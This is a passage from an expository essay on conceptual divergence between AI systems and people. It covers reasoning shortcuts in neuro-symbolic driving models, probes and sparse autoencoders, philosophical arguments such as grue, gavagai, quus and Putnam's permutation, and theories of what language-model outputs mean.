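# Conceptual divergence between AI systems and people, and formal methods for detecting it

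## What it means for a machine to use a concept differently

Conceptual divergence occurs when an AI system uses a concept consistently but with a meaning other than the one people would take it to have. For example, a system can satisfy every rule its designers wrote about pedestrians and still use "pedestrian" to mean something no person would have guessed. This matters because people rely on the concepts a system reports, both to understand its decisions and to prove that those decisions are safe.

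*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple driving system to show how the problem arises. A neural network takes an image from a dashboard camera and outputs yes or no for a few concepts, including "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed rule then turns these concepts into an action: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go. Researchers call this combination of a learned network and written logic neuro-symbolic. The network is trained on images paired with the correct action, but without concept labels, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

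The network could learn to swap the two concepts. It could also merge them, so that "red light" activates for both red lights and pedestrians, and "pedestrian" never activates.

| On the road | Intended concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts | Action under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
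| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

The action is right in every row, so no collection of images and correct actions, however large, can favour the concepts the designers intended over the unintended ones. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, stress that this holds even when the rule is correct, the data contain no errors and every combination of lights and pedestrians appears in training. Such an unintended assignment is called a reasoning shortcut.

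The car drives well, but its reports can be false. When someone steps into the road at a green light, the car stops, and the display reads "no pedestrian ahead, red light". An engineer who reads this is misled about both the road and why the car stopped. The consequences get worse when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose the same network is used in an ambulance, with an added rule that in an emergency the vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is present. With a person on the road, the network outputs "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. Formal verification would not prevent this. It could correctly prove that the ambulance never proceeds when the network's "pedestrian" concept is on, but that concept can be off when a person is on the road.

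A network's confidence may not reveal that its concepts are confused. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) point out in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that if a network is always certain of its concepts, users cannot tell which of them are confused.

The swapped car's concepts are easier to repair than the merged car's. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models whose concepts start out without names. It accepts a model as having the intended meanings if each learned concept matches exactly one true concept after reordering and reversible recoding, and if the later reasoning undoes those changes. By that standard, the swap is harmless until somebody attaches the names the wrong way round, and a handful of labelled images would correct that. Such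 images can't repair the merger, because a single "red light" concept now stands for three different situations.

### Mistakes, incoherence, divergence and missing concepts

Not every failure with a concept is a divergence. A network makes an ordinary mistake when it has the intended concept of a pedestrian but overlooks one in fog. A system is incoherent when it uses a concept in contradictory ways, so that no single meaning fits all its uses. For example, a chatbot might look at one photograph and answer yes to both "is there a pedestrian on the road?" and "is the road free of people?" The merged car diverges consistently, because it reports a red light every time a pedestrian appears.

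A machine and a person can also differ because one of them lacks a concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the example of a young child who watches equal amounts of liquid go into a short wide glass and a tall thin one. The child believes that the tall glass holds more because they do not yet have the adult's concept of volume. A network can likewise have a concept that people lack, as when it sorts images by a pattern for which people have no word.

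Of these four, only consistent divergence passes every consistency check, whether the check compares a system's outputs with one another, with the rules, or with the training labels. Ordinary mistakes make the outputs disagree with the labels. (Missing a pedestrian at a red light does no visible harm, but a network that misses many pedestrians will miss some at green lights too.) Incoherence makes the outputs disagree with one another, and an examiner can find it without knowing what people mean by the word. A missing concept has no uses to check, but the gap shows when a question requires the concept. Consistent divergence passes because a uniform change of meaning preserves all the relations between words, rules and actions. To detect it, someone has to compare the system's use of the word with the actual road, or with what a person would call the same scene.

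It can be hard to tell a mistake from a conceptual divergence. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If it misclassifies a wolf on grass, that looks like an ordinary error. The pattern of errors reveals the divergence, because a single alternative meaning predicts where they all fall. This divergence has a different source from the car's. Snow and wolves happened to appear together in the training pictures, so pictures of wolves without snow would separate them. The car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike whether or not they appear together, so more driving footage of the same kind changes nothing.

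### Extension and intension

Philosophers have long distinguished two things that people might share when they share a concept, its extension and its intension. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the rule or condition that determines what it applies to in any possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates the difference with "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same creatures in the actual world, though one can describe a world in which they apply to different creatures. Mathematically, an intension is a function from each possible state of the world to the extension the word would have there.

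Agreement on the cases seen so far is a weaker condition than having the same intension or the same extension. Concepts with the same intension have the same extension, and concepts with the same extension agree on any sample, but neither converse holds. For example, a car might apply "pedestrian" only to people on crosswalks. Its labels match those of human drivers on every training image in which people cross where they should, but differ when someone jaywalks, so the two concepts have different extensions despite agreeing on the sample.

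The logician Rudolf Carnap gave the classic example of words that share an extension but differ in intension. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), he imagined two linguists studying the speech of a German called Karl. One translates "Pferd" as "horse", the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the linguists could ask Karl whether each object in the world is a "Pferd" and still not learn which translation is right.

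The car's designers in the first driving example have less evidence than Carnap's linguists, who know which things Karl applies the word to. The designers observe only whether the car stops.

Carnap's remedy was to ask about possible cases as well as actual ones. The linguist describes an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead and asks Karl whether he would call it a "Pferd". His answer is evidence for one dictionary entry and against the other, so a claim about intension becomes an ordinary empirical hypothesis. (The rule-following argument, which questions whether any set of uses can fix how a rule continues, challenges this optimism.) Carnap also saw that people's own intensions have gaps. Karl may have no settled view on whether to call a creature halfway between man and dog a "Mensch" (human being), because he has never needed one. A machine that gives a definite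 answer in such a case has not diverged from human usage, so a fair test must use only cases where people do have a verdict.

In the same essay, Carnap extended the idea to a robot and distinguished two methods of studying it that still divide the field. An investigator can present the robot with objects and descriptions and record its answers, or use the robot's blueprint to calculate how it would answer any input. Carnap judged the second method more powerful where it is available, because it can give a general answer, while questioning covers one case at a time. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen applies the first method to a language model.

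### Looking inside a network

Developers can inspect every parameter of a neural network, but the parameters are not labeled with the concepts the network uses. Several tools exist to find those concepts.

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input. If a layer has 4,000 units, its activation is a vector *h* of 4,000 numbers. Later layers get information about the input only through vectors like this one.

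A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a network's activations. For pedestrians, they collect images with and without them, record *h* for each image, and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum of the entries of *h* compared with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activation carries the information, but not that the network uses it, or uses it under the expected name. In the merged car, a probe could well detect pedestrians in an early layer even though the output "pedestrian" never comes on.

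Probes need someone to choose the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder needs no concept labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, *h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant vector, the *d*'s are the directions, and the *f*'s are their weights, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Researchers call these directions features. A person names each feature afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it. Like Carnap's linguists, that person is forming a hypothesis about an intension from a sample.

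Other designers build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes it, first predicts a set of concepts that people have specified and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) divides such a model into one detector per concept, which gives the probability that the concept is present, and a front-end model that maps the concepts to a label. The design is appealing because a person can change "pedestrian" from no to yes and have the model recompute the answer. The correction helps only if the rest of the model uses "pedestrian" in the way the person does. Some of these models learn from images in which people have marked the concepts, which fixes the meanings of the names more firmly than the driving rule did, but the labelling takes extra work.

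When nobody has labeled the concepts, they are latent variables, which are quantities used in a model to explain observations but not observed directly. An infection rate that an epidemiologist infers from hospital admissions is one example. The driving network takes images as input and learns from actions, and its concept of "pedestrian" is whatever it computes between the two.

### Formal checks and kinds of evidence

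A formal check for conceptual divergence tests a stated condition on a system's behaviour, internals or specification that someone can verify by computation or proof. A condition on behaviour might require that the definition a model gives agree with the examples it accepts. A condition on internals might require that changing a certain activation alter the answer exactly as changing the concept should. A condition on a specification might require that only one assignment of meanings fit the rules. The driving rule fails this last condition, as the table above proves. Reading through a system's answers and finding them sensible can be useful, but it is not a formal check. Passing a formal check shows only that its condition holds, so a system can pass and still diverge in ways the condition doesn't cover.

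Several kinds of evidence bear on divergence, and some apply more widely than others. Philosophical arguments concern whether consistent use could ever fix a meaning, and what would make a machine's word mean one thing rather than another. Mathematical proofs give the conditions under which two minds that have learned from the same world can translate each other's concepts. For systems with explicit rules, enumeration can list or count every set of meanings that the rules and labels allow.

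Question-and-answer tests don't require access to a system's internals, but they rely on an assumption used in school examinations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a few well-chosen questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a limited number of ways. A machine, however, may misunderstand it in ways that examiners have not seen before.

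Researchers can compare a model's representations with people's to see whether the two group things the same way. With access to the activations, they can also search a network's features for concepts that are missing or mislabelled, and change an internal state to test whether the behaviour follows as the concept would require. Experiments with people test whether someone who works with a system notices a difference in meaning and can correct it. *Alignment Games* (2026) calls such differences conceptual misalignment when they affect the task at hand. It explains that noticing and correcting them is hard with generative AI because the person often ends up repeatedly correcting the output without getting to discuss the meaning that produced it.

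## Philosophical arguments that consistent use does not fix meaning

Four well-known arguments cast doubt on Carnap's view that a linguist could work out what Karl meant by "Pferd" by asking him about enough possible animals. Each starts with a speaker who uses a word with perfect consistency and constructs a second meaning that fits this use as well as the expected one does. The arguments put different things in doubt: which predictions a record of past cases supports, whether a foreign word has one correct translation, what fact about a speaker makes a word mean one thing rather than another, and what connects words to objects at all.

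### Grue and prediction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book from the mid-1950s. Given some time *t*, "grue" applies to things examined before *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

Suppose jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found every one green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* sets out the usual inference as a list of premises, from "emerald 1 is green" to "emerald 1,000 is green", followed by the conclusion that all emeralds are green. But each of those emeralds was also grue, because an emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before *t*, or blue and not examined until later. Replacing "green" with "grue" gives an argument of the same form with equally true premises, but its conclusion implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue. This doesn't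 require any emerald to change colour, and a grue emerald stays grue forever.

Philosophers had long known that past observations do not guarantee future ones. Goodman added that the form of an argument cannot even show which prediction the observations favour. A rule such as "if every observed F has been G, expect the rest to be G" supports the "green" and "grue" predictions equally. Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out for mentioning a time, because "green" also mentions one when it is defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen". "Bleen" applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

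Contrived predicates sometimes give the right prediction. Before 23 March 1962, xenon had not reacted in any test. One could define a predicate that applies to samples tested before that date if they fail to react, and to samples tested later if they do react. It fitted the test results as well as "inert" did. On the evening of 23 March, Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and got a compound. Xenon had not changed, but chemists had not tried that reagent before.

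Goodman's solution was that people are justified in extending "green" to new cases because they have often done so before, while nobody has a history of extending "grue". He called predicates with such a history entrenched. This ties good induction to the history of human language, so it gives little reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to make the same choices. There is more reason to expect them from a language model, since it learns from text full of words like "green", but it may also pick up regularities in the text that nobody has named.

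The car that applied "pedestrian" only to people on crosswalks had a grue-like concept, where jaywalkers correspond to the emeralds examined after *t*. New cases eventually expose such a concept, but someone has to decide how far to trust the car before those cases arrive.

### Gavagai and translation

*Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) made famous an example in which observing further cases would not settle what a word means. A linguist without an interpreter is trying to translate a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether speakers agree or disagree. Even this takes guesswork, because if people answer some questions with "Evet" and others with "Yok", the linguist must find out which one means yes,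 perhaps by repeating people's own remarks to them and seeing which answer they give.

Quine gave this procedure a precise form. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, is a pair of classes. One contains every sensory stimulation, up to some maximum duration, that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence. The other contains every stimulation that would prompt dissent. For vision, a stimulation is a changing pattern of light that reaches the eyes. The classes include stimulations that would prompt assent or dissent but never occur, so the definition separates "unicorn" from "goblin" although neither exists, as Carnap's questions about imaginary animals did.

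Even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the word "gavagai" might not apply to rabbits. It could apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. It could also name the scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Speakers would assent in the same situations whichever of these the word meant, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a stage and a part of it. Pointing does not settle the meaning, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

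The linguist might try asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" A rabbit that runs behind a bush and comes out again is one rabbit but several stages. But to ask this, the linguist must already have translated some local expression as "is the same as". If that expression really means "is a stage of the same animal as", a speaker who means rabbit stages will also answer yes. Quine argued that a translator can always make up for a change in one dictionary entry by changing others. Two complete translation manuals could then fit everything that speakers say, and everything they would say under any stimulation, while giving incompatible translations of countless sentences. According to this thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, the choice between the manuals is not "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

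Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes the rabbit example as the basis of an "argument from below", which holds that what a single word refers to can be divided up in different ways with little difference to which sentences come out true. The argument does not unsettle every translation. "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, corresponds to "there's a rabbit", and a linguist can identify a word for "not" by checking that it turns sentences people accept into ones they reject, and vice versa. Quine also admitted that he could not produce two complete rival translation manuals for a real language, because writing the second would mean redoing the whole translation. The case for full indeterminacy therefore rests on reasoning about what evidence a translator could ever have, and nobody has demonstrated such indeterminacy in an actual language.

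Good translators also avoid attributing silly beliefs to people. When someone answers a question with "yes and no", listeners assume the question has two senses rather than that the speaker is contradicting themselves. Quine generalised this into the maxim that if a translation makes people assert something obviously false, the translation is probably at fault. The maxim is riskier with machines, because a generous enough interpreter could always credit an incoherent chatbot with consistent use of some odd concept.

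Children still learn "rabbit", so something must narrow their choice. Psychologists often cite the gavagai example to illustrate the idea that a child who hears a new word faces infinitely many possible meanings. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, analysed this problem mathematically. Their ideal learner hears a word many times and keeps only the candidate meanings that have come to mind every time. They assume that the true meaning always comes to mind and that every other meaning has some chance of not doing so. They showed that if the learner has some ranking of candidates by plausibility, even a very weak one, it can identify the word's meaning in finite time, although infinitely many meanings may come to mind on each occasion.

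A learner who works by elimination fails if even one rival meaning comes to mind every time a word is used. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" always appear together, elimination will never separate them. Blythe and colleagues think this was the real point of the gavagai example, and that the learner can succeed only by finding one of the meanings more plausible from the start. Linguists do this in practice by assuming that speakers are enough like themselves to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That assumption can't be taken for granted with a machine, because its likeness to people is still in question.

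Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares engineers who study neural networks to the linguist, using the example of a classifier that learned "wolf" as snow. The comparison is apt, but the example is milder than gavagai because new pictures can separate wolves from snow, while nothing can separate rabbits from their parts. The merged car is an intermediate case, since its correct actions cannot reveal what its "red light" means but a labelled photograph can.

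### Quus and the fact that makes a word mean something

Quine's linguist could use only behaviour as evidence. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) lets the inquirer look at anything, including the speaker's thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented his argument as the one that had struck him in reading Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, so many philosophers attribute it to an imaginary author, "Kripkenstein".

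Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus. The number 57 is only an illustration. Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that everyone must have some number they have never added, since nobody has added them all. As Verheggen puts it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the sceptic asks what makes the person so sure that they used "+" in the past to mean plus and not quus, which is not a challenge to arithmetic itself.

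Goodman's problem was about which prediction to make, while Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus. The sceptic would still ask this of someone who knew everything about that person. A good answer must also explain why the person *ought* to say 125 if they want to keep to what they meant.

Remembered instructions do not supply such a fact. The person might recall learning to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But the sceptic can suggest that "count" in that instruction meant "quount", which is to count in the ordinary way unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, and in that case to answer 5.

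The dispositional account holds that someone means plus if they would answer with the sum when asked, whether or not anyone ever asks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Kripke's objections to it under finitude, systematic error and normativity. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them to the end, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. People also make systematic mistakes, and if someone always forgets to carry, the account implies that they have correctly computed some other function, when in fact they are adding badly. Finally, the account describes only what a person would say, so it leaves out what the meaning of the word requires them to say.

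Defenders of an account based on dispositions can say that the person would give the sum if they had unlimited time and memory. The sceptic replies that nobody knows what a person with such a changed brain would do. If the defender stipulates that the person would do what they meant, the account assumes the meaning it was supposed to explain. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and Jackman is among those who still defend a dispositional answer.

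Kripke's problem also applies to machines, even though engineers can read their programs, which was Carnap's second method for studying a robot. Kripke pointed out that machines are finite and can break down. Whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine was supposed to compute, and the hardware alone does not settle that. An engineer who calculates how a network would answer "68 + 57" has found one of its dispositions, but still has to say which answer would have been correct.

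Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, which also reports tests of whether models can form and apply general rules. Training gives a model probabilities for the next piece of text in various types of context, and one could treat these as a disposition that extends to new contexts. That works if the new contexts follow the same statistical pattern as the training data, but the sceptic asks what justifies that assumption. They also reject an appeal to the computational power of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers can in principle carry out any computation, but that includes quus as well as plus.

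One could instead hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state that nobody can explain in other terms. This view is hard to refute, but it leaves an examiner with nothing to look for.

### More examples and other people

A longer series of sums might settle which rule is being followed. In the theory of learning in the limit, a learner sees an endless stream of examples and revises its guesses as it goes. It succeeds if, after finitely many changes, it settles permanently on the right rule. Suppose that the rule is either plus or a version of quus with some threshold *n* in place of 57, and that every sum eventually appears in the stream. A learner can guess plus until it sees an abnormal answer of 5. It then takes the larger number in that sum as the threshold, and lowers the threshold whenever an abnormal answer appears with smaller numbers. This learner eventually settles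 on the right rule, whichever it is.

But nobody can tell when the learner has finished, since any finite run of ordinary sums also fits a version of quus with a higher threshold. Success also depends on which guess the learner tries first. A learner that always chose the lowest threshold compatible with its examples would keep raising it as the sums got larger, and would never settle on plus. And to supply the learner with a stream of correct examples, we must assume that the word's meaning already determines the correct answer to every sum, which is what the sceptic wanted explained. Barman and colleagues also conclude that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke's challenge.

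Kripke, responding on Wittgenstein's behalf, asked when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, instead of looking for a fact inside the speaker. They may say so if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so if the person starts to answer 5. Other people's corrections provide the standard for telling whether someone is following a rule or merely thinks they are, and a person considered in isolation has no such standard.

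The sceptic can ask the whole community the same question, since people together have only ever done finitely many sums. Wright (1984) accepts that communal agreement supports a thin notion of correct and incorrect usage. But he argues that a community is no more able than a solitary speaker to support the stronger notion, on which a word's meaning settles the correct answer in advance, whatever anyone goes on to say.

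The thin notion may be enough for testing machines. Barman and colleagues point out that people hold one another to a rule through continuing correction, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed set of judgments about fixed cases. They add that a practice determines which answers count as correct but does not explain what ability produces them, so a model's agreement with the practice does not show that it will keep agreeing.

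Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) propose a programme for aligning machines with people that is based on two ideas from Wittgenstein. The first is that the meaning of an expression lies in its use, and the second is that a rule never completely determines its own application. Wittgenstein asked whether the formula *y* = *x*² settles what a pupil must do at the hundredth step when the training stopped before it. They argue that people usually apply a rule in the same way because they share a culture, social groups and psychological traits, which the paper presents as layers of an onion with culture on the outside. Machines follow formal instructions without this background, so a machine told to store as many oranges as possible in a given space may crush them.

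Engineers often respond by adding exceptions, such as a ban on crushing, or by listing everything they value. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya argue that such lists are never complete and that people from different backgrounds would interpret them differently anyway. They propose training machines on examples of people carrying out commands in many contexts, together with information about who those people are. Trainers could also tell a machine only whether its action was satisfactory, because it could misread an explanation just as it could misread the original instruction. They also suggest building separate systems for groups of users with different expectations.

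Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya have not tested these proposals. Demonstrations and verdicts add to the record of past use, so the sceptic can still ask about the next case. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya concede that none of their methods settles how a rule applies in a situation nobody foresaw. Suppose a chess player with one minute to move knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. The players can argue about whether that time counts and make a new rule. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think machines cannot reassess a rule in this way. That is truer of hand-written programs than of current language models, which can discuss an unclear instruction and propose a ruling. People still have to accept a model's ruling before it becomes part of their practice.

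Their definition of alignment covers only performance, so the car with swapped concepts counts as aligned with its designers until its display, or its behaviour in an ambulance, surprises someone.

### Permuting what words refer to

Hilary Putnam argued that even if everyone in a community agreed on whether each sentence of their language is true, their agreement would not determine what their words refer to.

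Suppose a world contains only two objects, *a* and *b*, and a language has only two words, "Tom" and "cat", besides logical ones such as "not" and "every". "Tom" names *a*, and "cat" is true only of *a*. If we reinterpret the words so that "Tom" names *b* and "cat" is true only of *b*, "Tom is a cat" is still true, but because of *b* instead of *a*. "Something is not a cat" is also still true, but because of *a* instead of *b*. "Everything is a cat" is still false.

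The same holds for every other sentence. Write π for the swap, so that π(*a*) = *b* and π(*b*) = *a*. Under the new interpretation, a name for *x* becomes a name for π(*x*), and a predicate applies to π(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. Simple sentences such as "Tom is a cat" therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not", "and" or "or", because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Every" and "some" still range over the same two objects, and π(*x*) satisfies the same predicates under the new interpretation as *x* did under the old, so sentences with these words also keep their truth values. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, although both "Tom" and "cat" have changed their reference. The proof works for any number of objects, and for relations such as "chases" if we apply π to both members of each pair.

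Asking about possible situations, as Carnap recommended, does not remove the problem. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam defined "cat*" and "mat*", words whose reference varies across possible worlds.

| Possible world | "Cat*" applies to | "Mat*" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
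| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false | false |

The two sentences have the same truth value in every possible world, so they share an intension, even though "cat" and "cat*" do not. Someone who used "cat" to mean cat* and "mat" to mean mat* would still agree with everyone else about when the sentence "A cat is on a mat" is true.

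Putnam's example goes further than the rabbit example in one respect, because rabbit parts are at least where the rabbits are, while a cat* can be a cherry in an orchard when the conversation is about a cat indoors. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam meant this absurd result to count against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of mind-independent objects and that truth depends on how words correspond to them. He did not conclude that nobody can refer to cats.

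Putnam argues in *Realism and Reason* that the reference of "causes" can be permuted, just like the reference of "cat". This is his answer to the objection that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. After the permutation, the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" is still true, but "cat" refers to something else. Putnam could respond to any constraint a philosopher proposes that it is "just more theory", meaning more sentences that need an interpretation like all the others.

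Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that this confuses a constraint with a statement of the constraint. The causal theorist requires that cats actually cause the use of the word "cat", not that an interpretation make the sentence about causes true. Whether cats cause that use doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "causes".

Lewis himself favoured naturalness as the constraint on interpretation. Some classes group together things that are objectively alike, while others are arbitrary collections. Of the interpretations that fit what people say, the correct one assigns their words to the more natural classes. Cats are a fairly natural class, unlike cats*. The same constraint favours green over grue and plus over quus. van Fraassen (1997), in an article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that the division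 between natural and arbitrary ones is objective. Someone who doubts that any such division exists has no reason to accept Lewis's solution.

Even if Lewis is right, the natural concept is not always the one people intend. For the purposes of traffic law, people normally classify someone pushing a bicycle across the road as a pedestrian and someone riding it as a cyclist. It might be easier for a driving network to group all human figures together, including riders. If naturalness determined what the network's "pedestrian" meant, the term could well refer to this wider class, and the network's concept would still diverge from the designers'.

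### What a check can add to the record

A check that only reviews past answers cannot rule out a meaning constructed to fit all of them. The replies to the sceptics suggest what else such a check could use.

New cases can expose a grue-like concept if the examiner thinks of that concept and tests cases where it differs from the intended one. An examiner with access to a system's internals can also study how it would respond to inputs that nobody has tried. This method appeals to the system's dispositions, so Kripke's objection about mistakes still applies, because someone has to say independently what the system should have answered. The examiner also has to limit how the internals may be interpreted, since unrestricted translations can provably match a network to any algorithm.

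Another option is to limit the meanings under consideration, by listing them or by ranking simple ones above strange ones. The driving rule involves so few concepts that an engineer can go through all the alternatives. The engineer has to rule out the merged concept of a red light, because it produces false reports. Undetached parts of pedestrians can safely stay on the list, since a car that stops for them also stops for pedestrians, and by construction its reports will never mislead anyone.

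People's judgments about new scenes provide a standard that the system did not produce. They can also cover situations that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, as long as the examiner keeps asking and people have an answer.

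## Theories of what an AI system's words mean

Comparing a system's words with people's judgments makes sense only if the words mean something. Metasemantics is the theory of what makes an expression or internal state mean what it does. A semantic theory states that "Aristotle" refers to a particular Greek philosopher, while a metasemantic theory explains why it refers to him. Philosophers have several metasemantic theories of human language, and applying them to AI systems leads to different views of what a conceptual divergence would be and where to look for one.

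*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about Lucie, a mortgage applicant. Her bank uses SmartCredit, a neural network trained on millions of old cases to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors had given. It gives Lucie 550, a very poor score, and the bank turns her down. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question, because with other training data the same network could have learned to predict people's politics or favourite films. Some conventional programs are easier to interpret. Suppose a program divides 5009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards, always finds a remainder, and prints "5009 is a prime number". Its output is about primes because having no such divisor is what makes a number prime.

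Suppose the bank's screen reads "Lucie is high risk". These words are weak evidence that SmartCredit has the concept English speakers express with "high risk", since its programmers could have made the screen read "Lucie likes French films" without changing the network. There is a stronger case that a language model's words mean what they mean in English, because the model learned them from text that people wrote. But *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that fluency does not settle whether a model's words mean or refer to anything. Researchers disagree about this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

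### Speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with the example of Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal. The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about the equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. They argue that the point generalises because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions connect it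 to one of them. These intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against language models starts from how the models process text. A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words with numerical labels, and learns to predict the next token. The same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that a model has any way to encode the fact that its vectors stand for language. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which one it meant.

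The claim about "bat" is true only where the text enters the model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. The later vectors for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe implicit attitudes as internal units that correspond to expressions and explain how a speaker uses those expressions. Researchers can look for such units in a network, so whether models have implicit intentions is partly an experimental question.

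Training only on text is another reason for scepticism. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. Grindrod replies that statistical analysis often recovers variables that the data do not record directly. For example, in word vectors learned from raw text, the distance and direction from "king" to "queen" are about the same as from "man" to "woman". This suggests that a model can learn some aspects of meaning from text, though it does not show that "queen" refers to queens.

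Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how model outputs could be useful even if they are meaningless. They compare the outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and they think people read chatbot outputs the same way, choosing the interpretation most likely to teach them something.

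On this theory, a chatbot's sentence "Lucie is high risk" has no meaning that could differ from the English one, but it can still mislead a reader. The reader takes it as a claim about whether Lucie will repay a loan, while the chatbot's output might depend on her postcode instead. An examiner can detect this by testing the chatbot on applicants with the same finances but different postcodes, so such tests are useful despite the dispute over meaning.

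### Public language and history of use

Grindrod thinks sceptics ask the wrong question when they look for the mental states behind a model's words. People may have needed intentions to establish a linguistic convention, but it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses the convention needs them too. Grindrod applies two theories of language to models on this basis.

One theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a public body of information associated with it. Speakers he called producers deal directly with the thing named and add to this information, while consumers pick up the name and the information from other people. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. As support, Grindrod cites promising early results from models such as BERT and GPT-2, which could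 classify a name in a sentence as referring to a person, a place or an organisation without special training for the task. Grindrod's version omits Evans's requirement that speakers intend to take part in a naming practice.

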